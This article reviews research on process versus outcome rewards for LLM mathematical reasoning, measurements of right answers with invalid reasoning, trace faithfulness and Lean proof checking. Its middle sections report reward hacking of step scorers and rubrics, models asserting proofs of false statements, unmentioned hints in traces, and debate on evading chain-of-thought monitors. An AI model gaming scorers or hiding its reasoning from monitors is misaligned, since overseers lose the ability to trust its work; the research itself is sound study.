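Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. In the outcome-based version, the model learned from those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. In the process-based version, it learned to imitate solutions written by people. Some versions were also trained by reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward model. Each model then wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

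| Training | Chosen by | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then RL | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
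| Human solutions, then RL | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The two versions got similar numbers of answers right, but the outcome-based one made more faulty steps. The rates of faulty steps are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if a step counted as faulty only when both annotators objected, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

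The models in the last two rows differ only in the kind of reward model, and process labels gave no advantage there. The outcome reward model had apparently learned to check steps. Its predictions agreed with the process labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

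In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI revisited the question with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A process reward model trained on these labels scored each solution by multiplying the estimated probability that each step was correct. The researchers then had a fixed GPT-4 model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems and used each method to pick one solution per problem.

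| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The process model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The model also led by 72.9% to 63.8% on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used the large process model in place of human labelers, and training on process labels again gave clearly better results at every dataset size.

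This result is good evidence that a step scorer is better at picking out right answers. Lightman and colleagues deliberately didn't use the scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that rewarding steps would have improved the model's solutions.

### A proof writer and its verifier

*DeepSeekMath-V2* trains both a model that writes proofs and a verifier that grades them. The verifier lists the problems it finds in a proof and gives a score of 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or gaps, or 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored an initial set of proofs, and the verifier received a reward of 1 − |*s*′ − *s*| for each, where *s*′ was its score and *s* was the mathematicians' score.

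Under that reward, a verifier that correctly scored a bad proof 0 earned full marks even if the flaws it listed were imaginary. DeepSeek therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by this judgment. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as graded by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's proof scores.

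The proof writer has to assess its own proof as well. If *R*<sub>Y</sub> is the verifier's score for the proof and *R*<sub>Z</sub> the reward for the self-assessment, a properly formatted response earns

*R* = 0.76*R*<sub>Y</sub> + 0.24*R*<sub>Z</sub>

*R*<sub>Z</sub> depends on how close the writer's score is to the verifier's and on whether the flaws the writer reports are real. The table shows the total when the meta-verifier gives the written assessment full marks.

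| Verifier's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays better still.

As the writer improves, its mistakes get harder to spot, so the verifier needs new training examples. DeepSeek has the verifier read each new proof many times and uses meta-verification to check whether the flaws it reports are real. The proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed reports support, or 1 if no reading finds a genuine flaw. DeepSeek sends doubtful cases to experts or leaves them out. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labeling, and DeepSeek found that its labels agreed well with expert judgment. The danger is that the verifier may never notice some kind of flaw. The procedure would then label proofs with that flaw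 as flawless and train the next verifier on them.

For the competitions, the system kept 64 candidate proofs per problem, collected 64 verifications of each and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. It solved four problems and part of a fifth at the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

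The model's proofs for the problems it fully solved passed all 64 verifications, and on the other problems it could usually identify the real gap in its own proof. Repeated readings help much more if their mistakes are independent. In that case, a flaw that each reading has only a 10% chance of catching would survive all 64 about once in 850 times. Readings by the same model probably miss some of the same flaws, so the actual chance of a flaw surviving is higher.

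DeepSeek did not train a matching model with rewards for final answers alone, and many proof problems have no final answer to reward. So the results show that a model can pass a strict verifier's checks and be very accurate, but they don't show how much of the accuracy came from the verifier.

### Does an outcome reward improve the steps by itself?

Rewarding steps would matter less if rewarding right answers already made the reasoning valid. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it tends to. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who trained models on human approval.)

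Let *p* be the share of a model's traces that are valid, α the chance that a valid trace ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an invalid one does. The training algorithm GRPO compares each response's reward with the average reward for its problem. On average, valid traces score above that average by (1 − *p*)(α − β), and invalid ones score below it by *p*(α − β). Training therefore favors valid reasoning when α is greater than β.

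Suppose 20% of traces are valid (*p* = 0.2), and the answer is right for 90% of valid traces (α = 0.9) and 30% of invalid ones (β = 0.3). The average reward is then 0.42. Valid traces average 0.48 above that, and invalid traces 0.12 below. But 57% of the right answers come from invalid traces, and they get the same reward as right answers from valid traces. Training should especially favor unsound methods that nearly always work, such as recalling a memorized answer and writing some algebra around it. If those methods spread, β rises and the advantage of valid reasoning shrinks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in this way.

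Their experiment was a response to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which measured Pass@*K*, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts gets the right answer. Models trained with an outcome reward scored higher than their base models when *K* was 1, but lower when *K* was large. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

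Large values of *K* also reward guessing. The answers in AIME, an American competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, make the same criticism and propose a measure that requires a minimum level of reliability. Wen and colleagues' remedy, CoT-Pass@*K*, counts an attempt only if its reasoning is correct too. If *D* of *G* sampled responses have both a right answer and correct reasoning, it equals

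1 − C(*G* − *D*, *K*) / C(*G*, *K*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Suppose four of ten responses have the right answer but only one of the four is also valid. Pass@2 is then 67%, and CoT-Pass@2 is 20%.

An 8-billion-parameter model judged each reasoning trace several times, and the researchers reported results under three rules for accepting a trace: at least one approval, a majority, or unanimous approval. They also checked some verdicts on hard problems by hand. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed well ahead of its base model up to *K* = 1,024. The benefit was less apparent on two easier problem sets and absent on a set with many physics questions.

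The AIME 2025 result is the strongest, because the exam came out after the base model's training data cutoff. But it covers only one pair of models and relies on one small judge, which could have wrongly marked the base model's terse or untidy solutions invalid. Wen and colleagues also found that after 180 training steps their model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses contained flawed reasoning.

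Critics dispute how far the improvement goes. *Local Coherence or Global Validity* (2025) found that outcome-reward training made traces on GSM8K more coherent from step to step, but pointed out that locally consistent steps need not form a valid solution. Yu and colleagues cut traces short at each token to see how much the answer depended on the rest. On 19 of 40 tasks, the answer came to depend less on the trace during training. Dependence and sufficiency rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. These measures concern faithfulness and completeness, so they don't directly contradict a claim about validity, but they show that accuracy can rise while the written reasoning contributes less.

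Later evidence is mixed on the narrower question of whether outcome rewards give models new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some previously unsolvable ones became solvable, but that the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others as training continued. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training a model with about a billion parameters changed its outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Outcome rewards can evidently make reasoning more valid on hard mathematics, but not dependably enough to make step rewards redundant.

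### Rewarding the steps directly

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rewards on the same 4-billion-parameter base model. For each training problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric, a list of what a sound solution must do, such as checking that a divisor isn't zero. A small reward model then scored each whole solution from 0 to 10 against the rubric.

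On AIME 2024, the chance of at least one correct answer with sound reasoning in 1,024 attempts was 26.7% after outcome-reward training and 62.6% after rubric training. The chance of at least one correct answer, whether or not the reasoning was sound, also rose from about 58% to 84%, based on the reported gaps between the two measures. "Miracle steps", where a correct result appears without a derivation, fell from 175 cases to 50. Harmless slips increased from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

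This is the clearest case of accuracy and validity rising together, but Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training examples and judged which final solutions were sound. Human checks found that Gemini was a good judge and showed no bias toward the rubric-trained model. Still, Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the gain in accuracy may be due as much to a strong teacher model as to the rubrics.

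In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained step scorers without an answer key. A model checked every step of a solution 16 times, and the majority verdict became the label. They then used the scorers to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks when the scorer wrote out its reasons for each step. The average was 44.1% when the scorer gave only step verdicts, hardly better than the 43.9% from training that checked answers against a key. The quality of the checking therefore mattered more than the presence of step labels. Some of these benchmarks are small, and on each of the two AIME exams the lead over training with the answer key is one question.

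In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K and rewarded steps whose results matched those in the worked solutions. This produced a large gain in accuracy but none in validity.

| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces (45 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |

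According to the abstract, the process-only model produced more valid steps, but in the paper's results it had the fewest valid traces of any version, below even the untrained model's 56%. Its solutions were long, repetitive and often self-contradictory. Rewarding correct intermediate numbers evidently helped the model find the answer without making its whole argument coherent. The validity figures are rough because they come from only 45 problems.

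### When the model exploits the step scorer

A step scorer is a checker, so a model can learn to satisfy it without doing better work. Rahman and colleagues saw this happen in three ways:

- The model appended a different problem that it had already solved. The scorer evaluated that one and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real task fell to nearly zero.
- When part of the reward was the share of steps that were correct, the model split easy operations into many tiny steps. A solution with three good steps out of four scores 75% on this measure, and padding it with 16 trivial steps raises that to 95%.
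- When the reward divided credit by the number of steps, the model put its entire solution into one.

Format rules and penalties on the number of steps contained these tricks.

In other experiments, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, a warning sign that training was going wrong. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to repeat the same critique. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Phasing out the process reward between the 20th and 30th updates prevented the decline. The agent then scored about the same as one trained on outcomes alone on three types of task (0.568 against 0.559), and on a fourth it improved by 0.141 instead of 0.050.

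Rubrics for open-ended questions are easier to exploit, because there may be no right answer to check the response against. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues in which a judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's responses on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubric's weight was on things a response should mention, such as a particular fact about pregnancy. The model therefore learned to include more claims, and it did worse on the criteria about what to leave out.

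*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can rely less on any one criterion. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. However, training still doesn't penalize faults that the full rubric leaves out.

### What a task needs for step rewards to help

A process reward adds information to an outcome reward only if a checker can tell where a solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues note that the two kinds of label carry the same information when a solution is fully correct. In school algebra, a checker can usually identify the first mistake in a wrong solution. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with computer chip layout, where a program can measure power use and area but judging each design decision takes deep expertise. Rewarding the result is more practical there, and it lets the model find layouts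 that no expert would have approved halfway through.

The scorer also has to be very accurate, because its errors accumulate. If it has an independent 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each sound step, a sound 20-step solution has only a 67% chance of passing. At 5%, the chance is 36%, and training would favor short solutions over careful ones. General-purpose scorers may not be good enough. Mang and colleagues tested one on detecting right answers with unsound reasoning, and it scored about 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for the rubric model.

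Finally, rewarding sound steps makes answers more accurate only if working in steps is a good way to do the task. Most of the successes are in mathematics, where a checker can use logic to test whether each line follows from the one before. *PRO-Step* (2026) notes that research on step scorers still focuses mostly on this kind of formal reasoning. When a model answers questions by searching documents, a step can follow from the last and still misreport its source, so the scorer must also check the evidence. On the hidden-rules task, GPT-4o did much better when it answered without a reasoning trace. Rewarding better-argued steps on that task might improve the arguments but still leave the model less accurate than if it had answered directly.

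## How often does a right answer come with wrong reasoning?

Rewarding sound steps matters most if right answers often come with unsound steps. When people grade the steps, it is hard to measure how often this happens, because graders disagree, as Uesato and colleagues' annotators did. Puduppully and colleagues avoided this disagreement by having a program check every step.

### A problem about manatees

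The problems come from iGSM, a generator that other researchers built to study how models learn to reason. Here is one of them, slightly reworded. Each manatee has 18 ilea. Each salt marsh has three more manatees than a manatee has ilea. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as a salt marsh has manatees. Each estuary has two walruses. How many organs does a salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts, so 21 + 18 = 39 becomes 16. The correct trace is:

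1. Ilea per manatee: *w* = 18
2. Manatees per salt marsh: *A* = 3 + *w* = 3 + 18 = 21
3. Salivary glands per manatee: *Q* = *A* = 21
4. Organs per manatee: *m* = *Q* + *w* = 21 + 18 = 16
5. Organs per salt marsh: *z* = *A* × *m* = 21 × 16 = 14

The walruses are a distraction. The generator keeps a record of which quantities depend on which, so a program can make four checks:

- Every name that a step uses has a definition earlier in the trace.
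- Each step uses exactly the quantities it should.
- The arithmetic is right.
- The trace ends with the quantity that the question asks for.

A trace is valid if it passes all four checks. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail the arithmetic check. Writing *m* = *A* + *w* in step 4 would also make the trace invalid, even though *A* and *Q* are both 21, because the number of manatees in a marsh is not the number of glands in a manatee.

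Puduppully and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. They tested it on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths, some longer than any in training.

| Operations | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% |
| 21 | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| 22 | 67.8% | 21.4% |
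| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% |

A right answer almost always comes with a valid trace on problems of a familiar length, but nearly a third of right answers on the longest problems come with an invalid one. The model's training included only valid examples and created no incentive to hide anything. A second training run gave almost the same share at 23 operations, and training for twice as long lowered the share only to about 29%.

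At that length, 750 right answers had invalid traces. Just over half of these traces, 384, look fine unless the reader compares them with the problem. In one trace for another problem, the model added 7 to the number of an owl's cells instead of the number of its organs. Both numbers were zero, so the answer was still right.

The 31.6% depends partly on how strict the check is. In 234 of the 750 traces, a step used the wrong quantity but still got the right value. Accepting these steps would lower the share to about 22%. In another 119, the model got a wrong value and later multiplied it by zero, which removed the error. Zeros are so common in these problems that always answering 0 would be right about 15% of the time. In most real problems, a wrong step is more likely to lead to a wrong answer. On the other hand, the program doesn't check how a step combines its quantities. At 23 operations,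 109 traces passed all four checks and still led to a wrong answer.

### Traces from unrelated problems

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on examples that paired each problem and its right answer with a trace from an unrelated problem. One of these models, asked how many bones a shark had, wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, all equal to zero, and then gave the right answer, 11.

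These models answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, though none of their traces was valid. Most of those problems were short. The models solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only about 20% of those with 15. Beyond the training range they scored 16% to 17%, hardly better than always answering 0. A model trained to answer without writing a trace got 87.6% of the familiar problems right, so the unrelated traces apparently didn't help. The models must have solved the short problems internally.

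An invalid trace can still be useful. The researchers scrambled the words and symbols in only the first part of each training trace. A model trained with 30% of the sentences scrambled solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the model that wrote no trace. A model trained with 10% scrambled did as well as the model trained on clean traces. Neither model trained on scrambled traces wrote a trace that passed the checks.

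These models are tiny, and Puduppully and colleagues caution against applying their percentages directly to large ones. More generally, they found that the link between right answers and valid traces weakened as problems became less familiar. It is hard to judge how familiar a problem is to a commercial model, whose training data may include thousands of similar ones. Nwadike and colleagues say a model may have to reason through the fourth problem of some kind but may need only pattern completion for the 10,001st.

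### The right constant without a proof

Ordinary mathematical writing has no record of which quantities each step should use, so someone has to grade the steps. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) scored the same solutions for both answers and reasoning. They commissioned 200 new olympiad-level inequality problems, each with a short, easily checked answer.

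A simpler problem of the same kind is to find the largest *C* for which *a* + *b* ≥ *C*√(*ab*) holds for all positive *a* and *b*. Trying *a* = *b* = 1 gives 2 ≥ *C*, so *C* can't be more than 2. A model could stop there and answer 2, which is right. But one example doesn't show that 2 works for every other pair, and to show that, the model needs an argument, such as one based on (√*a* − √*b*)² never being negative.

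One language model judged the final answer. Four more judges checked the reasoning for conclusions drawn from a few examples, gaps in the logic, approximations where the problem needs exact values, and miscalculations. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and no fault found | Share of right answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
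| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.5% | 5.0% | 90% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |
| Average of 29 models | 43.0% | 5.0% | 88% |

The most common fault by far was a gap in the logic, which appeared in 85% of all solutions, right and wrong. About 60% of the solutions drew general conclusions from examples, and only 7% contained a miscalculation.

A solution failed if any one of the judges objected, and a skipped step counted as a gap even if everything written was true. Many of these solutions were therefore incomplete but not necessarily wrong. However, the prompt had asked for rigorous steps, and the judges agreed well with human graders, averaging 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They were least reliable on miscalculations, where they scored 0.80.

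Larger models got more answers right but were not much better at giving sound reasons. For o1, raising the limit on response length from 5,000 tokens to 40,000 made no difference to the share of fully sound solutions. Newer models have done much better. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 66.5% of the answers right, and 47.0% were right with no fault found in the reasoning. About 29% of its right answers therefore came with reasoning in which a fault was found.

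### From 30% to 98% in a year

The USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for full proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had 11 models attempt each of the six problems from the 2025 contest four times. Two experienced olympiad competitors graded the proofs for each problem. The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks.

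The models almost always claimed to have solved the problem. The only notable exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it couldn't give a rigorous proof. Human contestants, by contrast, usually know whether they have succeeded. The most common errors were in the logic, and o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them trivial. In one case, QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the conditions, but gave only 2 as its final boxed answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this error to training that rewards one clearly marked answer.

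By then, leading models were about as good as top human contestants in competitions that ask only for numerical answers. Their USAMO scores were much lower, but the gap doesn't show how often their right answers came with wrong reasoning, because the USAMO problems were different and harder.

Scores on the 2026 contest were far higher. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports results from MathArena, a testing platform run by ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. Language models graded the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. The last column below comes from another test, in which the researchers altered 87 statements from recent papers to make them false and asked models to prove them.

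| Model | Problems with a short answer | USAMO 2026 proofs | False statements it claimed to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 62.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 95.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 85.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 86.3% |

The strongest model of spring 2026 no longer showed a gap between finding answers and proving them, at least on competition problems. For the other models, accuracy on short answers predicted proof quality poorly. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were only four points apart on short answers, but GPT-5.4 scored twice as high on proofs. The USAMO has only six problems, and the researchers warn against using such small contests to rank models. The table can't show what share of right answers had faulty reasoning, because each column covers different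 problems.

The false statements are a harder test of whether a model's proofs can be trusted. Every proof of a false statement contains a mistake, yet even GPT-5.5 claimed to have a proof more than a quarter of the time. The prompts encouraged this by asking for a proof. But a mathematician who asks a model to prove a new conjecture may also be asking for a proof of something false, so high marks on olympiad problems, where a proof always exists, are little help in deciding whether to trust the result.

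Graders in both contests read finished solutions. A model that has learned to write a careful proof may still reach it through a private trace full of guesses and dead ends, so these scores don't show that the traces have become valid.

These estimates also depend on who does the grading. In 2025, human graders gave o3-mini's proofs 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, the overall result was 67.7% when human experts graded and 90.2% when Llama 4 Maverick did. The best automatic graders are now much closer to people. On the 2026 olympiad, GPT-5.4 gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same 47.0% as the human reviewers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 66.1%. Any estimate of how often reasoning is faulty will be too low if it relies on a lenient grader.

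### Counting without counting

In some traces, the answer doesn't come from any of the written reasoning. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in a string. A model's capacity was the length up to which it gave the exact number more often than not, and the median was 50 items. Turning on reasoning didn't change the median capacity across 77 matched pairs, although it used 224 times as many tokens in the median pair.

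Dai and Fan then examined the traces and found that in 434 of the 697 that led to a wrong answer or none, the result didn't follow from the visible reasoning. Some traces gave a number before any counting and then "confirmed" it. Others described a method without carrying it out, contradicted the answer, or broke off. Many models counted their own numbered list instead of the items in the prompt, and one of these lists ran to 1,000.

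Of 80 correct answers on strings longer than the model's capacity, 30 also came without a completed count. One model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count," which was the correct number.

A language model helped classify the traces, and some companies release only a summary of the reasoning, which might omit a count that the original contained. Counting identical items is also an unusual task. A model can write "50 so far" in its trace, but nothing in the string marks where the fiftieth item was. The same models do far better when each step has a name. One model with a counting capacity of 89 could follow a chain of about 300 links in which each word pointed to the next.

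### Which steps changed the answer?

Even if every step is valid, a reader may still want to know which ones mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* measures this by resampling. The researchers cut a trace off just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times, and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They then did the same with the step included. The importance of step *a* after text *s* is

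*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

where *V* is the chance of reaching the original answer without the step and *Q* is the chance with it.

In a long trace for a geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This did not change its chance of reaching the final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. This sentence looks much like the first, but it led the model to find a wrong sign, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94% and gave the sentence an importance of 0.42.

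In the main tests, on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, only about 2% of steps changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. The researchers asked other language models to find these steps from the text alone, and even the best scored far below the maximum that measurement noise allowed. The researchers then trained critics for this task and examined the 0.5% of steps that the better critics ranked as most important.

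| Share of the top-ranked steps that really mattered | Wrong solutions | Right solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Problems like those in training | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Problems from a different competition | 55–72% | 18–29% |

Because the measurements are noisy, even a perfect critic would score only about 56% to 72%. The critics scored close to this limit on wrong solutions and far below it on right ones. The researchers caution that part of this difference may be spurious. The decisive step in a wrong solution is often the one that states the final answer, and that step is easy to recognize. An obvious blunder may also be easier to spot than a good idea.

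An argument can need a step that has no measured importance. Suppose a model evaluating a long logical expression would work out the same sub-result every time. The answer depends on that sub-result, but writing it down doesn't change the model's chance of success, so its importance is zero. The measure only shows where the outcome was in doubt. A checker can therefore be good at judging whether steps are valid without being able to tell which ones changed the model's chance of success.

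Puduppully and colleagues give another example of how a trace's appearance can mislead. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities a question needs, and took this as evidence of planning. But in the training problems, the question always asks for the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity, the model sometimes kept calculating toward the last one. In the manatee problem, it tends to work out the organs in the marsh even if the question is only about salivary glands. These unnecessary calculations were still uncommon, appearing in 3.7% of correctly answered problems with 20 operations, compared with 0.4% for the original questions.

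### Hints that go unmentioned

In the best-known tests of faithfulness, researchers add a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model then switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful trace would mention the hint. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran such tests in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, following earlier work by Turpin and colleagues, and found that models often followed the hint without mentioning it. How often this happens varies a good deal between studies, and in *Lie to Me* most traces did mention the hint.

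Mentioning the hint isn't enough to show that the reasoning affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* repeated the test with 100 stories in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong, and added a hint that the writer was not. The small model gave the hinted answer 95% of the time with the hint and 37% of the time without it. The share of responses with at least one step that changed the likely answer fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. In most cases the hint had settled the answer before the reasoning began, and no step in the trace affected it, including the steps that mentioned the hint.

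Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) give the main reply in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Adopting a hint takes almost no computation, so a model can do it without writing anything down. In a task with many dependent steps, the model needs the trace to hold its intermediate results, which makes them much harder to hide. On this view, the hint experiments show that traces can omit simple influences, but not that a model could carry out a complicated plan without leaving signs of it.

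The results on iGSM partly support the reply. Models that wrote unrelated traces did well on short problems but fell to chance on long ones, as expected if long problems require a trace with the right content. But Puduppully and colleagues point out that a trace can be wrong even when the model's answer depends on it. Their 31.6% comes from problems of 23 operations, on which the model that wrote no trace did no better than the models that wrote unrelated traces. A trace that the answer depends on can also be partly unreadable, as the scrambled traces were. Language drift can have the same effect.

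## Does a computer-checked result have to be right?

People who grade proofs disagree, and language models that grade them can be far too lenient. A proof assistant removes most of this uncertainty, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated rules. But it can only check the statement someone gives it, which may not be the one people care about.

### How Lean checks a proof

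Lean is a programming language and now the most widely used proof assistant for AI-written mathematics. An author writes a formal statement in Lean, followed by a proof. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* explains that Lean then checks the proof in two stages. A large program called the elaborator translates the author's shortcuts into a minimal logical language, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks the translated proof one step at a time. The kernel should reject any bad proof the elaborator produces, so trusting the logic mainly requires trusting the kernel.

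The kernel takes some axioms for granted. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones:

- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- It is possible to choose an element from any collection that isn't empty.
- Objects that a mathematician has grouped as equivalent can count as equal.

In Lean, authors can add their own axioms or fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder "sorry". Both are easy to detect because Lean can list everything a theorem assumes.

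Lean has had bugs, including some in the kernel. Programmers have therefore written versions of the kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Even with the risk of bugs, a computer can check a long proof far more strictly than people can. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that spheres can't be stacked more densely than grocers stack oranges. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then organized a computer check, which took from 2003 to 2014.

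The Lean kernel is very nearly sound, meaning it almost never accepts a wrong proof, but it is far from complete. It rejects a correct argument in ordinary mathematical English, however clear, until someone writes out every step in Lean. Until recently, that work was the main drawback of using the kernel, but AI has greatly reduced it.

### A valid proof of the wrong thing

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. Suppose (this example is invented) that an AI system gives Lean the following version:

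For every even natural number *n* > 2, there are primes *p* and *q* such that *n* − *p* − *q* = 0.

In school algebra, *n* − *p* − *q* = 0 means the same as *n* = *p* + *q*. But Lean's natural numbers don't include negative numbers, so subtraction stops at zero: 10 − 11 is 0, and so is 0 − 2. A proof can therefore use any prime larger than *n* for *p* and 2 for *q*, and finish in a few lines. Lean correctly accepts the proof because the statement is true, but the statement isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

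One way to catch the mistake is to change the statement into something false and see whether the proof still works. A version for odd numbers should be unprovable, because 11 is not the sum of two primes. Here the same proof works with "odd" in place of "even".

Something similar happened in an earlier attempt to formalize the Riemann hypothesis. In the *Zulip Chat Archive*, a record of discussions among Lean users, the person who made the attempt admits that they did not understand how Lean handles restrictions on where a function is defined, and that they presented a sketch as a finished formalization.

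### Disputes over what a proof has settled

A formal statement can also match the official wording of a problem and still leave people dissatisfied. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-written proof, with a Lean version, that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity, a point where the velocity becomes infinite in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements, labeled A to D. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI proved C and D, using a fluid with a smooth external force acting on it.

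Members of the Lean community ran the proof through checkers they had built, and it passed. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* reports that mathematicians still debated whether it answered the original question. The external force is probably a large part of the reason. *Quand l'intelligence artificielle s'attaque aux sept énigmes mathématiques du millénaire* (Bellal, 2026) lists the problem without a force separately, with a solution claimed in November that nobody had verified. OpenAI didn't change the question, since statements C and D allow a force. But the proof doesn't settle whether a fluid can break down without one, and a proof assistant could not have detected that limitation.

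Mistakes can also enter through added axioms. Nine days after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the company Axiom Math released about 1.33 million lines of Lean extending it to two large families of number systems. Inc. Russia reports that this work takes three published theorems as axioms. Lean checks that the conclusions follow from them, but specialists still have to compare Axiom's wording with the original papers. If a condition is missing from any of the three, that axiom could be false, and a false axiom can be used to prove anything.

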